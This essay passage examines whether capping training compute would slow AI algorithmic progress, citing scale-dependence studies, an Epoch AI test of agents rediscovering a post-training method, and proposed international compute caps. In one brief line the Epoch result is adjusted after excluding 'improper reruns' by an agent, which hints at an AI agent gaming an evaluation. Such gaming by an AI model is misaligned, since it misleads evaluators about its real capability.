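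Some researchers already choose problems that keep experiments small. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tests research agents on a public competition to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a set accuracy in as few steps as possible. The agents start from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record is 2,600, or 21% fewer. Most of the successful changes improve the optimiser. Work like this would continue under almost any compute cap, but a gain on a small model may not carry over to a large one.

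### Innovations that show their value only at scale

Saving compute by running small experiments fails if a method looks useless in them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit in large training runs. It measures the benefit as compute-equivalent gain, the compute needed with the old method divided by the compute needed with the new one to reach the same result. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute, and a gain below 1 means it needs more.

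They added several methods to small versions of GPT-2 and trained each model for 50,000 steps. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention saves memory by letting the attention heads share some of their calculations. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings encode each token's position in the text.

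| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A team with enough compute for only the smaller model would have rejected the first two methods, although companies later used multi-query attention in large models such as Google's PaLM. Its main benefit there is faster text generation, which a test of training efficiency does not measure.

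However, the evidence is limited, because two model sizes that differ by a factor of about two cannot establish how a method behaves at a thousand times the scale. One result also looks wrong. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a clearly lower error than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), so its gain as Sanderson and colleagues define it should be above 1, not 0.96. If the reported gain is wrong, the benefit of scale is larger than they report.

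The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods also changed with scale, falling by almost half in the larger model. This matters as much as the first problem for research under a compute cap, because a team limited to small models could also adopt methods that turn out to contribute little at scale.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested more systematically whether new methods help more at larger scales. An influential earlier analysis of published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had found little sign that they do. Gundlach and colleagues instead trained their own models, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters, and compared Transformers with LSTMs, the networks that processed text one word at a time before Transformers replaced them.

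The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Most later improvements, by contrast, had small gains that stayed about the same at every size tested. Gundlach and colleagues then extended the trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated these gains over an LSTM:

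| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data (the Chinchilla scaling laws) | 3.7 |
| Methods that help equally at all scales | 2.6 |
| **All together** | **About 3,360** |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The exact factors are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from tiny models across several orders of magnitude, and they acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might have done better. The two changes still made up most of the total when the researchers varied the difference in scaling by 25% in either direction. They may even have understated scale dependence, because they counted mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that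 put that gain at 7-fold and 20-fold, and rising with compute.

Counting innovations ignores how much each one contributed. Barnett's method gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor improvement to memory use, yet the Transformer accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Its estimated total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would have stayed under the GPT-2 cap even if the true total were 25 times higher. The Chinchilla scaling laws, at 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, would have used 55 times the cap. If innovations were weighted by their effect, those allowed under the cap would have made up much more than half of the progress.

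Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute make scale-dependent methods harder to discover as well as to use, since such methods may look unremarkable in small tests and go unnoticed. Their own Transformer results suggest that a scale-dependent method can still show promise early, because an eightfold gain in a tiny model is hard to miss.

Chinchilla is a better example of the problem. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended too little data for large models, partly because they relied on small ones. Their recommendations differ only slightly from Chinchilla's at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the gap widens at larger sizes. Researchers later also traced the error to details such as the treatment of embedding parameters, so with hindsight someone might have found the right recommendations with much less compute.

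In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that if discoveries depended on experiments near the frontier, progress should have slowed as frontier runs became too expensive for more than a few to take place, but it has not. Josephson, who worked on the study with Sanderson, replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects.

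Barnett's trends show that experiments have shrunk relative to the largest models, as Davidson's argument would predict, while their compute has grown quickly in absolute terms, as Josephson's would. A cap fixed at GPT-2's compute would prevent that growth, so past success with relatively small experiments is weak evidence that research would continue as before under the cap.

### Would research change direction?

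A simple model from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, shows how a cap could make further discoveries useless:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms increase capability only while A is below T. If a cap holds T at 100, capability cannot exceed 10,000 however much the algorithms improve. This example is a deliberately extreme case of scale dependence.

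But Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found so many methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a permanent cap, they would have had a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups with little compute do now. Barnett similarly suggests that scarcity could lead researchers to different innovations.

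Compute grew throughout the period that the catalogue covers, so the historical data cannot show which innovations researchers would have found in place of those a cap blocked. It can only show how a cap would have affected the innovations in the catalogue. Even a perfect count of blocked innovations would therefore probably overstate the loss, by an unknown amount.

### A test of how far compute alone goes

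*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave AI agents a fixed amount of compute and asked them to match a known discovery. The agents had to invent a way to improve a model after pretraining. Their target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two main agents had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

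Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours. If the chips were H100s running at 1% to 35% utilisation, that is 10²⁰ to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, broadly similar to the GPT-2 cap. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after Epoch AI adjusted for slower training and excluded improper reruns. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents benefited from lucky results and used part of their GPU-hours on nearly identical runs that tested nothing new.

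The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still did not fully match its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially reconstructing the method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Implementing an idea was therefore a separate obstacle from coming up with it.

Cunningham and colleagues report a similar limit in a test by METR, an AI evaluation group, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

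More compute would not obviously have helped in either test, so the compute required for a discovery depends on who is looking for it. We can't measure that dependence from two tests with different tasks. Epoch AI's test also covered only one invention and did not give a human team the same budget for comparison. Even so, an estimate of the compute skilled human researchers need should not be applied to AI agents without adjustment, or vice versa. Agents may also improve quickly enough to make these results obsolete.

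### The caps that governments might actually set

Barnett also concludes from his catalogue that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. DeepSeek's five entries support this conclusion. Their reported experiments total 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which the company's 2,048 H800s could perform in about nine days at 35% utilisation. Even at 15 times the reported compute, the experiments would take less than five months. Export controls may still limit the size of the models that a company can train with its new methods.

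Formal proposals for caps are also much looser than the ones Barnett tested. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, including Barnett, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP, and banning clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

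None of the 36 innovations reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, even when all its reported runs are added together. Since the limit applies to single runs, unreported experiments wouldn't change this unless one of them was far larger than anything published. For 24 innovations, the reported total is below 10²² FLOP, so no published run would have needed approval. The same is true of some innovations with larger totals, because their compute was split across many smaller runs. For example, the largest fill-in-the-middle run took 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, a sixteenth of the project's total.

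Limits like these would therefore leave most research on algorithms possible, so Scher and colleagues propose separate restrictions on research. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) also argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so a fixed threshold would allow increasingly capable models.

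Forethought disagrees about the strength of that argument. If most past gains came from methods that work better at larger scales, part of the measured fall in compute requirements came from growing training runs, and the fall would slow once a cap stopped that growth. A cap would then stay effective longer than the estimates imply, and governments would have less need to restrict research. Restricting research while compute kept growing would also be harder than it seems, because larger experiments would make good methods more obvious.

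The level of the cap matters to this dispute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated their 3,360-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 77 times below the proposed cap of 10²⁴. Developers under that cap could keep all the gains in the estimate, and could make the scale-dependent ones somewhat larger by using more compute, up to the limit. A cap at GPT-2's compute would eliminate some of the gains.
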